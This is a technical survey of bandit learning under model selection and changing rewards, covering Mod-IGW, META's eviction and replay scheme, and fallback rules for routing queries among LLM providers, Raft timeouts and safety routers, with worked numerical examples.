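Krishnamurthy, Propp and Athey (2024), in *Towards Costless Model Selection in Contextual Bandits*, consider Marinov and Zimmert's result too pessimistic, because it pairs a very simple class with a very complex one. They assume that at least one class contains the truth and add two conditions:

- Complexity increases gradually, so that each class has a successor at most ω times as complex.
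- Returns diminish, so that each such step up improves the best available policy by no more than the step before.

Suppose the classes use 1, 2, 4 and 8 visitor features, and their best policies earn 0.40, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.57. Both conditions then hold with ω = 2. If the features were useful only in combination, the policies might instead earn 0.40, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.57, and returns would not diminish. An operator can satisfy the first condition by adding classes, but the second depends on the problem. The paper supports the second condition partly with scaling laws for neural networks, which describe prediction error rather than the reward of the best policy.

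The conditions help because, when a class is too simple, a slightly richer class contains a clearly better policy. The learner's existing data are varied enough to evaluate the policies in that richer class, so it soon detects that the current class is too simple.

Mod-IGW checks for errors in the model instead of waiting for rewards to drop. It compares two estimates of a policy's average reward, one from the model's predictions and one from received rewards, reweighted using the probability of each action. In the two-arm example, the flat line predicts an average reward of 1 if everyone saw arm 1. The reweighted rewards give about 0.5, because they include the few visitors below 0.5 who saw arm 1 through exploration. Ordinary prediction error is a poorer signal. If a random half of visitors click on a page, even a perfect model has a mean squared error of 0.25, and the learner can't determine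 how much of the error is noise.

When the estimates disagree too much, Mod-IGW moves to the exploration rate of a richer class. It may have explored too little before, so it also briefly stops lengthening its epochs while the model improves. Moving from complexity 1 to 256 typically takes two such epochs. Earlier methods restarted from scratch at this point, and Safe-FALCON stops learning.

For typical classes, regret is at most of order

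ω²·K·dᵢ₋₁/βᵢ₋₁² + βⱼ·T + √(dⱼ/dᵢ)·√(K·dⱼ·T),

up to logarithms. Here d is a class's complexity, and β is how far its best policy falls short of the best overall. The bound holds for every pair i ≤ j as long as the algorithm has not rejected class j, so the lowest value counts. If i and j are both the simplest correct class, βⱼ is zero and the last term is the regret of a learner that knew the class from the start. The first term doesn't grow with T, so the choice of class is costless in the long run.

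It can take a long time to get there. In the example with 1 to 8 features and two arms, a learner that knew the right class would have a bound of 4,000 after a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, while Mod-IGW's lowest bound is about 8,300. In a very short run, such as 100 rounds, the simplest class can give a better bound than the correct one (31 instead of 40). If the two conditions fail, Mod-IGW can still match Marinov and Zimmert's trade-off.

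Mod-IGW has no fallback policy and no floor on rewards. It responds to a failing model by exploring more, which may lower rewards further in the short run. A company that needs protection during that time would have to add a separate safeguard, such as a budget test.

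## Evicting and retesting arms when rewards change over time

Safe-FALCON and regret balancing both assume that visitors stay the same. If visitors change, a good page can become poor, and a page the learner evicted long ago can become the best. *Tracking Most Significant Arm Switches in Bandits* (Suk and Kpotufe, 2022) presents META, a learner for this situation. META evicts arms that fall behind, retests them at random times, and starts again when no arm has an acceptable record.

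In this paper, an arm is safe if it has not lost much to the best arm over any interval since the current phase began. The operator does not name a trusted arm, and the learner does not know which arm is safe.

### Significant regret and phases

The mean reward of every arm may now change from round to round in any way, as long as the whole sequence is fixed before the run starts. The benchmark is the best arm in each round, which may change over time. Regret against this benchmark is called dynamic regret.

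Let δₜ(a) be the gap in round t between the mean of the best arm and the mean of arm a. With K arms, arm a has significant regret on the interval from s₁ to s₂ if

δₜ(a), summed over t = s₁, …, s₂, is at least √(K·(s₂ − s₁)).

The threshold is roughly what a good learner would lose in that many rounds even if the means never changed, so playing an arm that stays below it is about as good as the learner can do.

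The first phase starts in round 1 and ends as soon as *every* arm has had significant regret on some interval within the phase, though the intervals may differ between arms. Suk and Kpotufe call this event a significant shift, and it starts the next phase.

Suppose pages A and B swap places every 100 rounds, while page C is always a close second:

| Rounds | Mean of A | Mean of B | Mean of C | Page that becomes unsafe |
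|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.58 | B, in round 74 |
| 101–200 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.58 | A, in round 174 |
| 201–300 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.58 | none |
| 301–7,400 | alternates | alternates | 0.58 | none |
| 7,401–7,500 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.58 | C, in round 7,499 |

Page B loses 0.2 per round at first, and after 74 rounds its total loss of 14.8 reaches the threshold. Page C loses only 0.02 per round, so it stays safe for almost 7,500 rounds, although it is never the best page. The best page changes 74 times before the first significant shift. A learner that showed C throughout would get about 150 fewer clicks than one that always showed the best page.

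### Estimating gaps and evicting arms

META keeps a set of active arms and plays one of them uniformly at random in each round. To estimate how much more reward arm b gives than arm a, it multiplies the received reward by the number of active arms. The result is positive if it played b, negative if it played a, and zero if it played any other arm. With three active pages, a click on b counts as 3 in b's favor. Like the reweighted losses in the adversarial schemes, the estimate is correct on average.

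It then adds up these estimates over intervals. The learner evicts arm a if, on some interval, another arm's estimated total lead over a exceeds

log T · √(C₀·max(K·(s₂ − s₁), K²)),

where C₀ is a constant that must be large enough for the proof. This test is much slower than the definition of significant regret. With C₀ = 1, T = 10,000 and three arms, a page that always trails another by 0.2 stays active for about 6,400 rounds, compared with the 74 rounds after which it has significant regret.

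The test compares an arm with one fixed rival over the whole interval, because the learner can't tell which arm was best in each round. In the timeline, neither A nor B is ever more than two clicks ahead of C over any interval, since each of their good spells is followed by a bad one. A learner with accurate estimates would therefore never evict C, even after round 7,499.

Earlier methods looked for changes in each arm's mean reward. META tests the gaps between arms instead, so it ignores changes that affect all arms equally, such as a holiday when every page gets fewer clicks.

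### Why evicted arms have to come back

Eviction alone fails if an evicted arm improves. Suppose the learner now shows only C, and B's mean rises from 0.40 to 0.80. C's clicks don't change, so the learner can't detect B's improvement from its data. Over the next 100,000 rounds, it gets 22,000 fewer clicks than it would have by showing B. Abbasi-Yadkori, György and Lazić (2022), in *A New Look at Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits*, retest evicted arms for this reason.

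The problem remains even if rewards have no noise and a single play reveals an arm's mean. Zhang (2026), in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, works out the cost for a simple case. The current arm always pays 0.5, the alternatives pay 0.5 − g, and at some unknown time one of them may rise to 0.5 + g. A learner can test a random alternative with probability p in each round. With two alternatives, g = 0.25 and a million rounds, the choice of p has these consequences:

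| Probability of a test | Expected cost of testing if nothing changes | Average wait for the improved arm | Reward forgone during that wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004% | 10 | 50,000 rounds | 12,500 |
| 0.14% | 354 | 1,414 rounds | 354 |

Zhang proves that no learner can improve on this trade-off by more than a constant factor. A learner that loses almost nothing when rewards are stable must therefore risk a large loss when they change.

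### Replays and restarts

META retests arms in replays, which are short runs that start with all K arms active again. It works in episodes. In the s-th round after the start of an episode, a replay of length m begins with probability

1/√(m·s), for m = 2, 4, 8 and so on.

If it draws several lengths in the same round, it uses the longest. On average, an episode of 10,000 rounds has about 25 scheduled replays of 64 rounds and six of 1,024. Longer replays are rarer but can detect smaller differences. Ignoring logarithms, a replay of m rounds can detect an average gap of about √(K/m), which for three arms is 0.22 after 64 rounds and 0.05 after 1,024.

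The schedule limits the total regret from replays. A replay of length m has regret of order √(Km), and an episode of M rounds has about 2√(M/m) replays of that length. The product is 2√(KM), which doesn't depend on m, so each of the roughly log₂ T lengths adds the same amount of regret.

The whole procedure is as follows:

1. At the start of an episode, the learner puts every arm on a master list and makes every arm active.
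2. It plays active arms at random and evicts those that fail the test, both from the active set and from the master list.
3. When a replay begins, all arms become active, and the learner tests them on data from the replay. Another replay may interrupt this one.
4. When the replay ends, the learner returns to the arms it was playing before, minus any that have failed in the meantime.
5. When the master list is empty, the episode ends and the learner starts again from step 1.

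A replay can remove an arm from the master list but cannot put one back. If only C is left on the list when B rises to 0.80, a long enough replay shows B ahead of C. The learner then evicts C, which empties the list and triggers a restart that returns B to regular play.

### Why the safe arm usually survives

With probability at least 1 − 1/T², the estimated total leads are accurate for every pair of arms on every interval, to within an error of order log T·(√(K·(s₂ − s₁)) + K). The constant C₀ makes the eviction threshold larger than this error, so an arm that fails the test must truly trail some rival by more than √(K·(s₂ − s₁)). Its total shortfall against each round's best arm is at least as large, so it has significant regret by definition.

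If the rival is not active, the estimate treats its reward as zero, which only makes eviction harder. An arm without significant regret therefore stays on the master list unless the estimates are unusually bad. This also means the learner restarts only if a significant shift has occurred during the episode.

The harder part of the proof concerns shifts that the learner has not yet detected. The safe arm of the new phase may be one that the learner evicted in the old phase, while an outdated arm is still on the master list. Suk and Kpotufe divide the new phase into segments on which the outdated arm loses about log T·√(Kn) to the safe arm, where n is the segment's length. A replay that starts in the first half of a segment and lasts at least n rounds makes both arms active. It keeps the safe arm and collects enough data to evict the outdated one. The regret bound still holds if a few segments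 have no such replay, and the random schedule makes it very unlikely that many segments lack one.

### Regret in terms of significant shifts

Suk and Kpotufe prove that expected dynamic regret is at most

C·log³ T × the sum of √(K × phase length) over all phases.

If there are L̃ significant shifts, total regret is at most C·log³ T·√((L̃ + 1)·KT). The learner does not need L̃ or the times of the shifts as inputs. The bound applies only to the total, so regret in any single phase may exceed that phase's share.

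Earlier regret bounds counted more of the changes in rewards. AdSwitch, by Auer, Gajane and Ortner, was the first algorithm to achieve regret of order √((L + 1)·KT) without knowing L, the number of times any arm's mean changes. An older algorithm, EXP3.S, could replace L with S, the number of changes in the best arm, but only if the operator knew S. Without knowing S, the best guarantee was of order √(ST) + T^(3/4). For ten changes in a million rounds, the second term is ten times the first. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues removed the second term with ArmSwitch, which schedules retests for each evicted arm separately and has regret of order √((S + 1)·KT). Suk and Kpotufe removed it at the same time.

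Another family of bounds uses the total variation V, which adds up the largest change in any arm's mean from each round to the next. META satisfies this kind of bound too. For the first 7,400 rounds of the timeline, ignoring constants and logarithms, the bounds compare as follows:

| What the bound counts | Amount | Bound on regret |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in any mean, or in the best arm | 73 | 1,282 |
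| Total variation | 14.6 | 1,487 |
| Significant shifts | 0 | 149 |

Showing the worst page in every round would lose 1,480, so the first two bounds say almost nothing here.

However, the logarithms make the stated bound large. With three arms, no significant shift and C = 1, it is about 4.6 million for a million rounds, more than the learner could possibly lose. Suk and Kpotufe note that a different eviction threshold reduces the logarithmic factors, which lowers the bound to about 110,000. Their paper is purely theoretical.

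The result also depends on rewards that do not react to the learner, unlike those in Marinov and Zimmert's impossibility result for changing rewards.

### Smooth drift and faster rates

Rewards often change gradually rather than abruptly. *Adaptive Smooth Non-Stationary Bandits* (Suk, 2024) proves two results about META's approach, only one of which needs a safe arm.

The first assumes that each arm's gap to the best arm changes smoothly over time. A parameter β measures how smooth the change is, and λ limits its size. When β = 1, a gap can change by at most λ/T per round. At higher values of β, the speed of change must itself vary gradually. META's regret is then of order

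√(KT) + T^((β+1)/(2β+1)) · λ^(1/(2β+1)) · K^(β/(2β+1)),

up to logarithms and a factor of √(β + 1). No learner can do better than this order for a given β. Ignoring K and λ, the second term for a million rounds is 10,000 when β = 1 and about 4,000 when β = 2. META does not need to know β or λ.

Smoothness helps because it makes phases long. In a phase of n rounds, any arm that was the best at some point must later have had a gap of at least about √(K/n); otherwise the arm would still be safe. At a drift of λ/T per round, a gap that large takes many rounds to develop. With β = 1, λ = 1, three arms and a million rounds, each phase lasts at least about 14,400 rounds, so there are at most about 70 phases.

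The second result gives much lower regret if one arm stays safe during the entire run. When means are fixed, a learner's regret can be of order log T times the sum of 1/Δ over the worse arms, where Δ is an arm's gap to the best. If the means change, a learner that knew when they changed could restart each time and incur this regret once per stable period. In general, no learner can match that without knowing the change times, because looking for the changes adds too much regret.

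With a safe arm, Suk shows that simple random elimination achieves this rate or a better one without replays. Its regret is of the same order as that of an oracle that plays all arms equally and drops each one as soon as it has lost too much. Suppose one page's click rate is always 0.2 higher than those of two others, and all three rates rise and fall together 1,000 times in a million rounds. Ignoring constants, the restarting learner's regret is about 138,000, while Suk's bound is about 138 because the gaps never change. The bound of order √(KT) would be 1,732.

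The exact condition allows for the shrinking set of active arms. Let Gₜ be any sequence of sets from which arms can only be removed, and let |Gₜ| be the number of arms left in round t. For every such sequence there must be an arm a for which, on every interval,

the sum of δₜ(a)/|Gₜ| is at most C·√(the sum of (log T)/|Gₜ|).

If all K arms remain, a safe arm a loses at most C·√(K·n·log T) in any n consecutive rounds. The elimination algorithm depends on at least one arm staying safe. Otherwise, it may never return to an evicted arm that has become much better.

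Smooth drift does not guarantee that the condition holds. Suk shows that the condition holds if the gaps and their derivatives, with time measured as a fraction of the run, are all at most √(K/T). For three arms and a million rounds, this limit is 0.0017, so every page would have to be almost as good as the best one. Above the limit, worst-case regret is at least of order √(KT), which is 1,732 here, and grows with λ. For β = 1 and λ = 1, it is of order 14,400.

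### Evicting regions of a continuous set

A seller who can set any price between 0 and 1 has infinitely many arms and cannot retest each one. Nguyen, Gaucher and Vernade (2025), in *Non-Stationary Lipschitz Bandits*, assume that in every round the mean rewards of two arms differ by no more than the distance between the arms. An arm has significant regret on an interval from s₁ to s₂ if its total gap there is at least log T·(s₂ − s₁)^(2/3). Apart from the logarithm, this threshold matches what a good learner would lose with a fixed reward function. A phase ends when every arm has had significant regret.

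Their algorithm, MDBE, evicts whole bins of arms. At depth d, it divides the range into 2^d equal bins, so depth 3 has eight bins of width 0.125. It evicts a bin if, on an interval of at most 8^d rounds, another bin's estimated total lead exceeds

c₀·log T·√(max((s₂ − s₁)·2^d, 4^d)) + 4·(s₂ − s₁)/2^d.

The first term allows for chance, as in META, and the second allows for bias. The learner may already have evicted part of a bin, so the prices it still tries there may not represent the whole bin. This bias is limited because rewards within a bin differ by at most the bin's width. If a bin fails the test, every price in it has significant regret with high probability, and the learner also evicts all the smaller bins inside it.

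The learner runs replays at several depths. Detecting a change of size Δ among 2^d bins takes about 2^d/Δ² rounds. For Δ = 0.25, that is 1,024 rounds with 64 bins but only 128 with eight, so coarse replays can find large changes in fewer rounds. Each sale also provides data at every active depth. For example, a price of 0.30 lies in both the bin from 0.25 to 0.5 and the one from 0.25 to 0.375. The learner restarts when it has evicted every bin at its finest current depth.

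Nguyen and colleagues prove regret of order L̃^(1/3)·T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, where L̃ is the number of significant phases, and show that no learner can achieve a better order. They did not run experiments or study how much computation the method needs. The test is also slow in practice. With c₀ = 1 and T = 1,000,000, the learner would evict one of 64 bins only after it had trailed another by about 0.28 per round over 262,144 rounds.

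### No floor for an arm named in advance

These guarantees limit only the total regret relative to the best arm in each round. They don't set a floor relative to the current page or any other arm the operator might choose beforehand. The losses can come at the start, when META plays every arm equally often. For example, if the current page has a mean of 0.5 and ten alternatives have means of 0.1, then with C₀ = 1, T = 10,000 and accurate estimates, META evicts the alternatives after about 5,800 rounds. By then it has lost about 2,100 clicks compared with the current page, while a 10% floor would have allowed a loss of about 290.

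A safe arm in this sense can also have very low rewards. If every page's reward drops from 0.6 to 0.1 at the same time, the gaps stay the same and no arm becomes unsafe.

In *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization*, Zhang, Zhu and Xie (2026) measure performance against a threshold fixed in advance instead of against the best arm, which can change. They count only the amount by which the chosen arm's mean falls below the threshold, and assume that at least one arm is above it at all times. If the means never change, the expected total shortfall can stay below a constant for any number of rounds T. With L stable periods, where L is at least 2, the lowest achievable shortfall is of order L·log T, so even one change at an unknown time makes it grow with T. The shortfall can stay constant despite changes if the same arm is always above the threshold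 and no arm that meets the threshold later falls below it.

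## Fallback rules in running systems

Most of the schemes so far learn about an option only by using it, so a user has to see the result even when it is bad. A company that buys answers from language models can often avoid this by sending a provider a test question with a known answer and checking the reply without showing it to any user. FACET, a router built by He and colleagues, uses this idea to choose among providers of the same open-weight model, which anyone may download and host.

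### A provider that was right 56% of the time

He and colleagues recorded how 11 providers of the model Llama-3.3-70B answered 150 school math problems. The cheapest provider charged $0.21 per million tokens (short pieces of text) and got 96% right, while the worst charged $1.27 and got 56% right. On a test of general knowledge, the same two providers scored 81% and 78%, so a single test would not have shown whether the expensive one was acceptable.

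Every provider's answer to every problem was on record, so the researchers could replay a stream of queries and look up the result of any choice. A cost-aware version of Thompson sampling came close to the best single provider within hundreds of queries. It avoided the 56% provider partly because that provider was also expensive. If the provider had been cheap, an optimistic learner would have sent users to it before measuring how badly it performed.

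### Probing without serving

FACET's safe arm is a dependable provider called the anchor. Every other provider needs a separate certificate for each task, such as math or programming. The router works as follows:

1. It uses known prices, speeds and availability to find providers that might save money.
2. It sends test questions to those without a certificate. Meanwhile, users get answers from the anchor or from a certified provider.
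3. It certifies a provider that has at least 12 scored answers, is within 8 points of the best provider on that task, and is no more than 3 points below the required accuracy.
4. It serves the cheapest certified provider and keeps scoring its answers. If quality drops, the provider loses its certificate.

Conservative UCB pays for exploration with reward saved up from earlier rounds, whereas FACET pays for test questions.

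The monitoring in step 4 uses a running score. Suppose a certified provider had an accuracy of 96% and the requirement is 91%. Each wrong answer adds 1.25 to the score, each right answer subtracts 0.11, and the score never goes below zero. The provider is removed once the score passes 4.6, which four wrong answers in a row are enough to cause. If accuracy fell to 56%, users would receive nine or ten answers on average before the provider was removed, and if it fell to 86%, about 57.

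The rule guarantees that an uncertified provider never serves a user, but a certified provider may still be bad. In this example, a candidate needs 11 correct answers out of its first 12. A provider with a true accuracy of 56% passes that check about 1% of the time, but one with a true accuracy of 80% passes 27% of the time. FACET also never removes the anchor, so an anchor that got worse would stay in use. He et al. give a formula for how quickly the monitor detects a sudden drop, but no bound on regret or on the total number of bad answers.

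### What FACET's tests measured

The table shows the share of replayed queries that went to a provider below the required accuracy. The last column comes from a separate stream that mixed three tasks.

| Scenario | FACET | Without the anchor | One certificate for all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest provider is bad from the start | 0.0% | 8.3% | 6.7% |
| Certified provider gets worse | 0.4% | 5.6% | 3.2% |
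| No cheap provider is very bad | 1.2% | 0.0% | not reported |

The anchor helped only when there was a cheap, bad provider to avoid.

Another replay, averaged over 40 runs, separated the effect of the certificates from that of the monitor. A simpler router tested every provider once every 400 queries. When a good provider got worse between tests, this router sent 17.3% of queries to a provider below the requirement. Adding FACET's monitor reduced that to 0.45%, about the same as FACET itself. When the cheapest provider was bad from the start, the monitored router sent 0.17% of queries to a provider below the requirement, and FACET sent at most 0.02%. The monitor therefore provided most of the protection. The certificates mainly made testing cheaper, at $21 to $35 per run instead of $487.

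In runs of 3,000 queries, FACET cost 29% more than an ordinary learner, a version of UCB that uses only recent data, and gave 257 substandard answers instead of 296. At that rate, FACET is worth using only if avoiding one substandard answer is worth the price of about 17 ordinary queries. Its detector is designed for sudden failures. When quality declined gradually, 5.3% of FACET's answers came from a substandard provider, compared with 1.3% for the best alternative.

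All of this depends on scoring answers correctly. When a random 20% of scores were wrong, FACET sent at least 95% of traffic to the anchor, which was safe but costly. A judge that favors a bad provider does more harm. If it passes 90% of the wrong answers from a provider that is right 56% of the time, that provider appears to be right 96% of the time. With this much bias in the replay, an average of 72.6% of queries went to the bad provider. Scoring the test questions against known answers cut the average to 5.0%, although it was still 99.4% in the worst of 40 runs. Also checking 5% of served answers cut the average to 0.4%.

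He and colleagues also ran FACET for 36 hours with 12 live providers. The 538 queries came from benchmarks, not customers, and the run cost 7.5 cents. The average price fell from $0.92 per million tokens in the first 100 queries to $0.21 after query 300. FACET cost 57% less than the anchor alone would have, including the 130 test questions. The run showed that FACET can move traffic to a cheaper provider, but it did not test the monitor because no provider's quality collapsed. Small samples had led FACET to reject good providers, so the live version required at least 20 scored answers and allowed for sampling error.

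### BALLAST's cautious timeout

A fallback rule can also be a simple count of failures. *BALLAST* (Wang, 2025) uses one for Raft, a protocol that keeps copies of a database on several servers in agreement. One server acts as leader and sends regular signals to the others. If another server receives no signal for a randomly chosen period, called the timeout, it calls an election. Several servers may stand at once and split the vote if timeouts are too short, but longer timeouts also extend the time the database can't accept new data after a leader fails.

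BALLAST lets each server choose among three timeout ranges: 150–300, 300–600 and 600–1,200 milliseconds. The server normally picks one with a linear version of the UCB rule, based on recent signals and failed elections. After three failures in a row, it must use the longest range until two elections have succeeded.

The main simulation had 30 runs of 60 simulated seconds each, with long network delays, crashes and a temporary split in the network. Recovery time is the average length of the periods when the database could not accept data.

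| Method | Recovery time | Share of time unable to accept data |
|---|---|---|
| Standard random timeouts | 1,100 ms | 35.9% |
| Fixed cautious timeouts | 311 ms | 3.8% |
| Timeouts based on recent signal delays | 195 ms | 3.1% |
| Adjusting signals and timeouts together | 106 ms | 5.9% |
| BALLAST | 154 ms | 4.2% |

BALLAST recovered twice as fast as the fixed cautious timeouts, but total downtime was about the same. In clusters of 21 servers, BALLAST had 15.7% downtime, compared with 3.3% for the fixed timeouts.

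The fallback rule mainly prevented failed elections. In a separate test with repeated network splits, removing the rule raised the rate of failed elections by 23% but cut recovery time by 8% and downtime by 6%.

A setting that is safe for one server can also be unsafe if every server uses it. Wang tested this by narrowing each timeout range to one millisecond, so that servers with the same setting started elections at almost the same time. With fixed cautious timeouts, the cluster failed to recover within 60 seconds. It recovered in 24 seconds on average with BALLAST, and in 0.7 seconds with standard random timeouts. Adding at least 20 milliseconds of random variation reduced BALLAST's recovery time to 0.24 seconds.

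Wang also tested a prototype that used real Raft software. On three servers emulated on one machine with artificial network faults, BALLAST took 588 ms to recover, compared with 911 ms for random timeouts and 1,293 ms for fixed cautious timeouts. On three Amazon cloud servers without artificial delays, the times were 2,385, 2,306 and 2,644 ms, in the same order, which are too close to rank the methods reliably. Neither test involved a production database.

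Wang offers no formal guarantee for the fallback rule. A bad choice can make the database unavailable, but it cannot corrupt the data, because BALLAST leaves Raft's rules for agreement unchanged.

### Replacing models under a cap

Operators often cannot keep every model available. Microsoft's Azure service, for example, limits each resource to 32 standard deployments by default. *Near-Optimal Online Deployment and Routing for Streaming LLMs* (Li and Li, 2025) studies how to choose which models to run as new ones appear.

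StageRoute divides a run of T queries into K stages. At the start of each stage, it adds new models to the candidates and computes an upper bound on each model's quality and a lower bound on its cost. Using these optimistic estimates, it picks the best set of at most M models that fits the budget and each model's traffic limit. Only these models can answer queries until the next stage. StageRoute drops a model when others look more promising, whereas an eviction test would keep it until the data ruled it out. A dropped model can return at a later stage.

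This rule favors new models. With 11 models, 36,497 queries, a 5% failure probability and the confidence widths from the theory (leading constant 1), a new model that averages 0.5 keeps an upper bound of 1 until it has answered about 240 queries. An established model that has averaged 0.8 over 5,000 queries has an upper bound of 0.91. Suppose the router can use at most two models at a time, each for at most half the traffic. If two new models appear and the budget allows it, they replace both established models for a whole stage. If the new models average 0.3 instead of 0.8, a stage of 1,000 queries loses 500 points of quality, and the router cannot return to the established models before the stage ends.

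StageRoute therefore does not protect any incumbent model. An operator could reserve one of the M places for a trusted model, which would leave one fewer place for trying new models. Li and Li do not analyze this option.

They do prove a bound on regret relative to the best mix of models available at each stage. If N models appear over the run, regret is at most of order

√(MKT) + NT/(MK),

up to logarithmic factors. The first term is the cost of learning which deployed models are best, about √(MT/K) in each of K stages. The second reflects the wait for a trial, since trying N models M at a time takes N/M stages of T/K queries each. With a million queries, 27 models, 100 stages and a cap of nine, each term is 30,000. With a cap of three, they are about 17,000 and 90,000. If K is of order T^(1/3) and M of order N^(2/3), the total is of order N^(1/3)·T^(2/3).

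No algorithm can do better than order T^(2/3) in the worst case, even if it can run every model at once. The proof divides the run into about T^(1/3) periods and makes a different model slightly better in each. For a million queries, that gives 100 periods of 10,000. If the best model is ahead by 0.01, identifying it takes about 1/0.01² = 10,000 queries, which is the whole period. The learner therefore loses about 100 per period, or 10,000 in total. Both bounds grow with T at the same rate, but the upper bound also grows with the number of models.

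The main experiment replayed recorded answers from 11 models to 36,497 queries. It started with five models, added one every 5,000 queries and allowed five at a time. Over ten runs, StageRoute's regret grew much more slowly than that of random selection or a rule that ranked models by quality per unit of cost. The confidence parameter was 0.1, where the theory would require about 16, so new models had a much smaller advantage than in the example above.

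### Choosing the fallback from past requests

An operator without a trusted model has to choose a fallback from data, and the best choice may change with the requests. In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) measure this effect for safety routers, which send each request to the model with the lowest predicted risk of a harmful answer.

Researchers usually compare such a router with the best single model, and at least one major benchmark picks that model using the test results. Bhatti and Vaddina call the resulting level of harm a false floor, because an operator cannot know in advance which model will achieve it. The floor is a standard for comparison and does not guarantee users a minimum level of safety.

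One study used recorded answers from 44 models to 393 harmful requests in seven categories. It picked the safest model on some categories, tested it on others, and compared it with the model that was safest on the new requests. The table gives the rate of harmful answers.

| Models to choose from | Safest on past categories | Safest on new ones, in hindsight | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
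| 2 | 23.0% | 18.7% | 4.3 |
| 3 | 19.5% | 12.8% | 6.7 |
| 5 | 16.2% | 6.5% | 9.7 |
| 44 | 11.3% | 0.0% | 11.3 |

The difference was only 0.3 to 3.0 points when past and new requests came from the same categories. In a second collection, where AI agents encountered malicious instructions, the difference rose from at most 0.4 points to about 2.8 when the test used new kinds of tasks.

The hindsight model in the table can differ from one group of new requests to the next. The safest single model gave harmful answers to 3.3% of all 393 requests. Using one hindsight model for the whole test reduces the difference to between 2.2 and 8.4 points.

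The router's apparent benefit also depends on which model it is compared with. On new categories, it never beat the hindsight model. Compared with the model an operator would have picked from past data, it reduced harm by 0.7 to 3.1 points on average, but the median difference was zero because in most cases it sent every request to that same model.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Two automated judges scored the answers, and an answer counted as harmful if either judge flagged it. With one judge alone, the 11.3-point difference for 44 models shrinks to 1.2 points. Bhatti and Vaddina set a test for the effect in advance, and only three of seven safety collections met it. All of these analyses used recorded answers, not a deployed router.

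FACET partly addresses this problem by certifying providers separately for each kind of task, so a provider with good results in math is not automatically certified for programming. It sends unfamiliar tasks to the anchor, which protects users only if the anchor is good at those tasks too.

### Rules that run on customer traffic

OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many model providers, uses a similar rule with real customers. *Auto Exacto* (Oliva, 2026) describes how the company sorts each model's providers into three groups about every five minutes. Providers with enough data and no problems come first, those with too little data come next, and outliers in speed, errors or benchmark scores come last. The rule applies by default to requests that let the model call outside tools, such as a search function.

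OpenRouter also probes providers without serving the answers to customers. According to OpenRouter's *Auto Exacto* documentation, each benchmark run tests one provider's endpoint and needs at least 50 science questions or 45 customer-service tasks to count. An endpoint moves to the back of the list if its score falls more than two standard deviations below a baseline, the median score from about the first three weeks of testing that model. It may still receive requests when the others are unavailable.

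After the change, the rate of faulty tool calls fell by 88% for one model and 80% for another, from about 8% to about 1%. For a third model, it fell by only 16%. These are the company's own before-and-after figures, covering about two days, and Oliva reports no control group. The rule does not guarantee customers a minimum quality.

There appears to be no published account of a live deployment that guarantees performance relative to a baseline, though companies may run such systems without describing them. Anjarlekar, Etesami and Srikant (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Personalized LLM Routing with Online Preference Learning*, prove a related guarantee. With high probability, their router meets a target share of satisfactory answers over the whole run. It has a fallback model that satisfies users at a known rate above that target. They tested the router in simulations and a case study of language-model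 routing.

The router tracks how far satisfaction has fallen behind and gives quality more weight when the shortfall grows. But it uses optimistic estimates for the other models, so it may try an unproven one before the fallback. It also aims above the target to allow for bad luck, by a margin of

5·√(2 log(4/δ) / T),

where δ is the permitted probability of failure. For δ = 0.05 and 10,000 requests, the margin is about 15 percentage points, which turns a 90% target into an impossible 105%. A fallback that satisfies 95% of users could reach the raised target by itself only in runs of more than about 88,000 requests.
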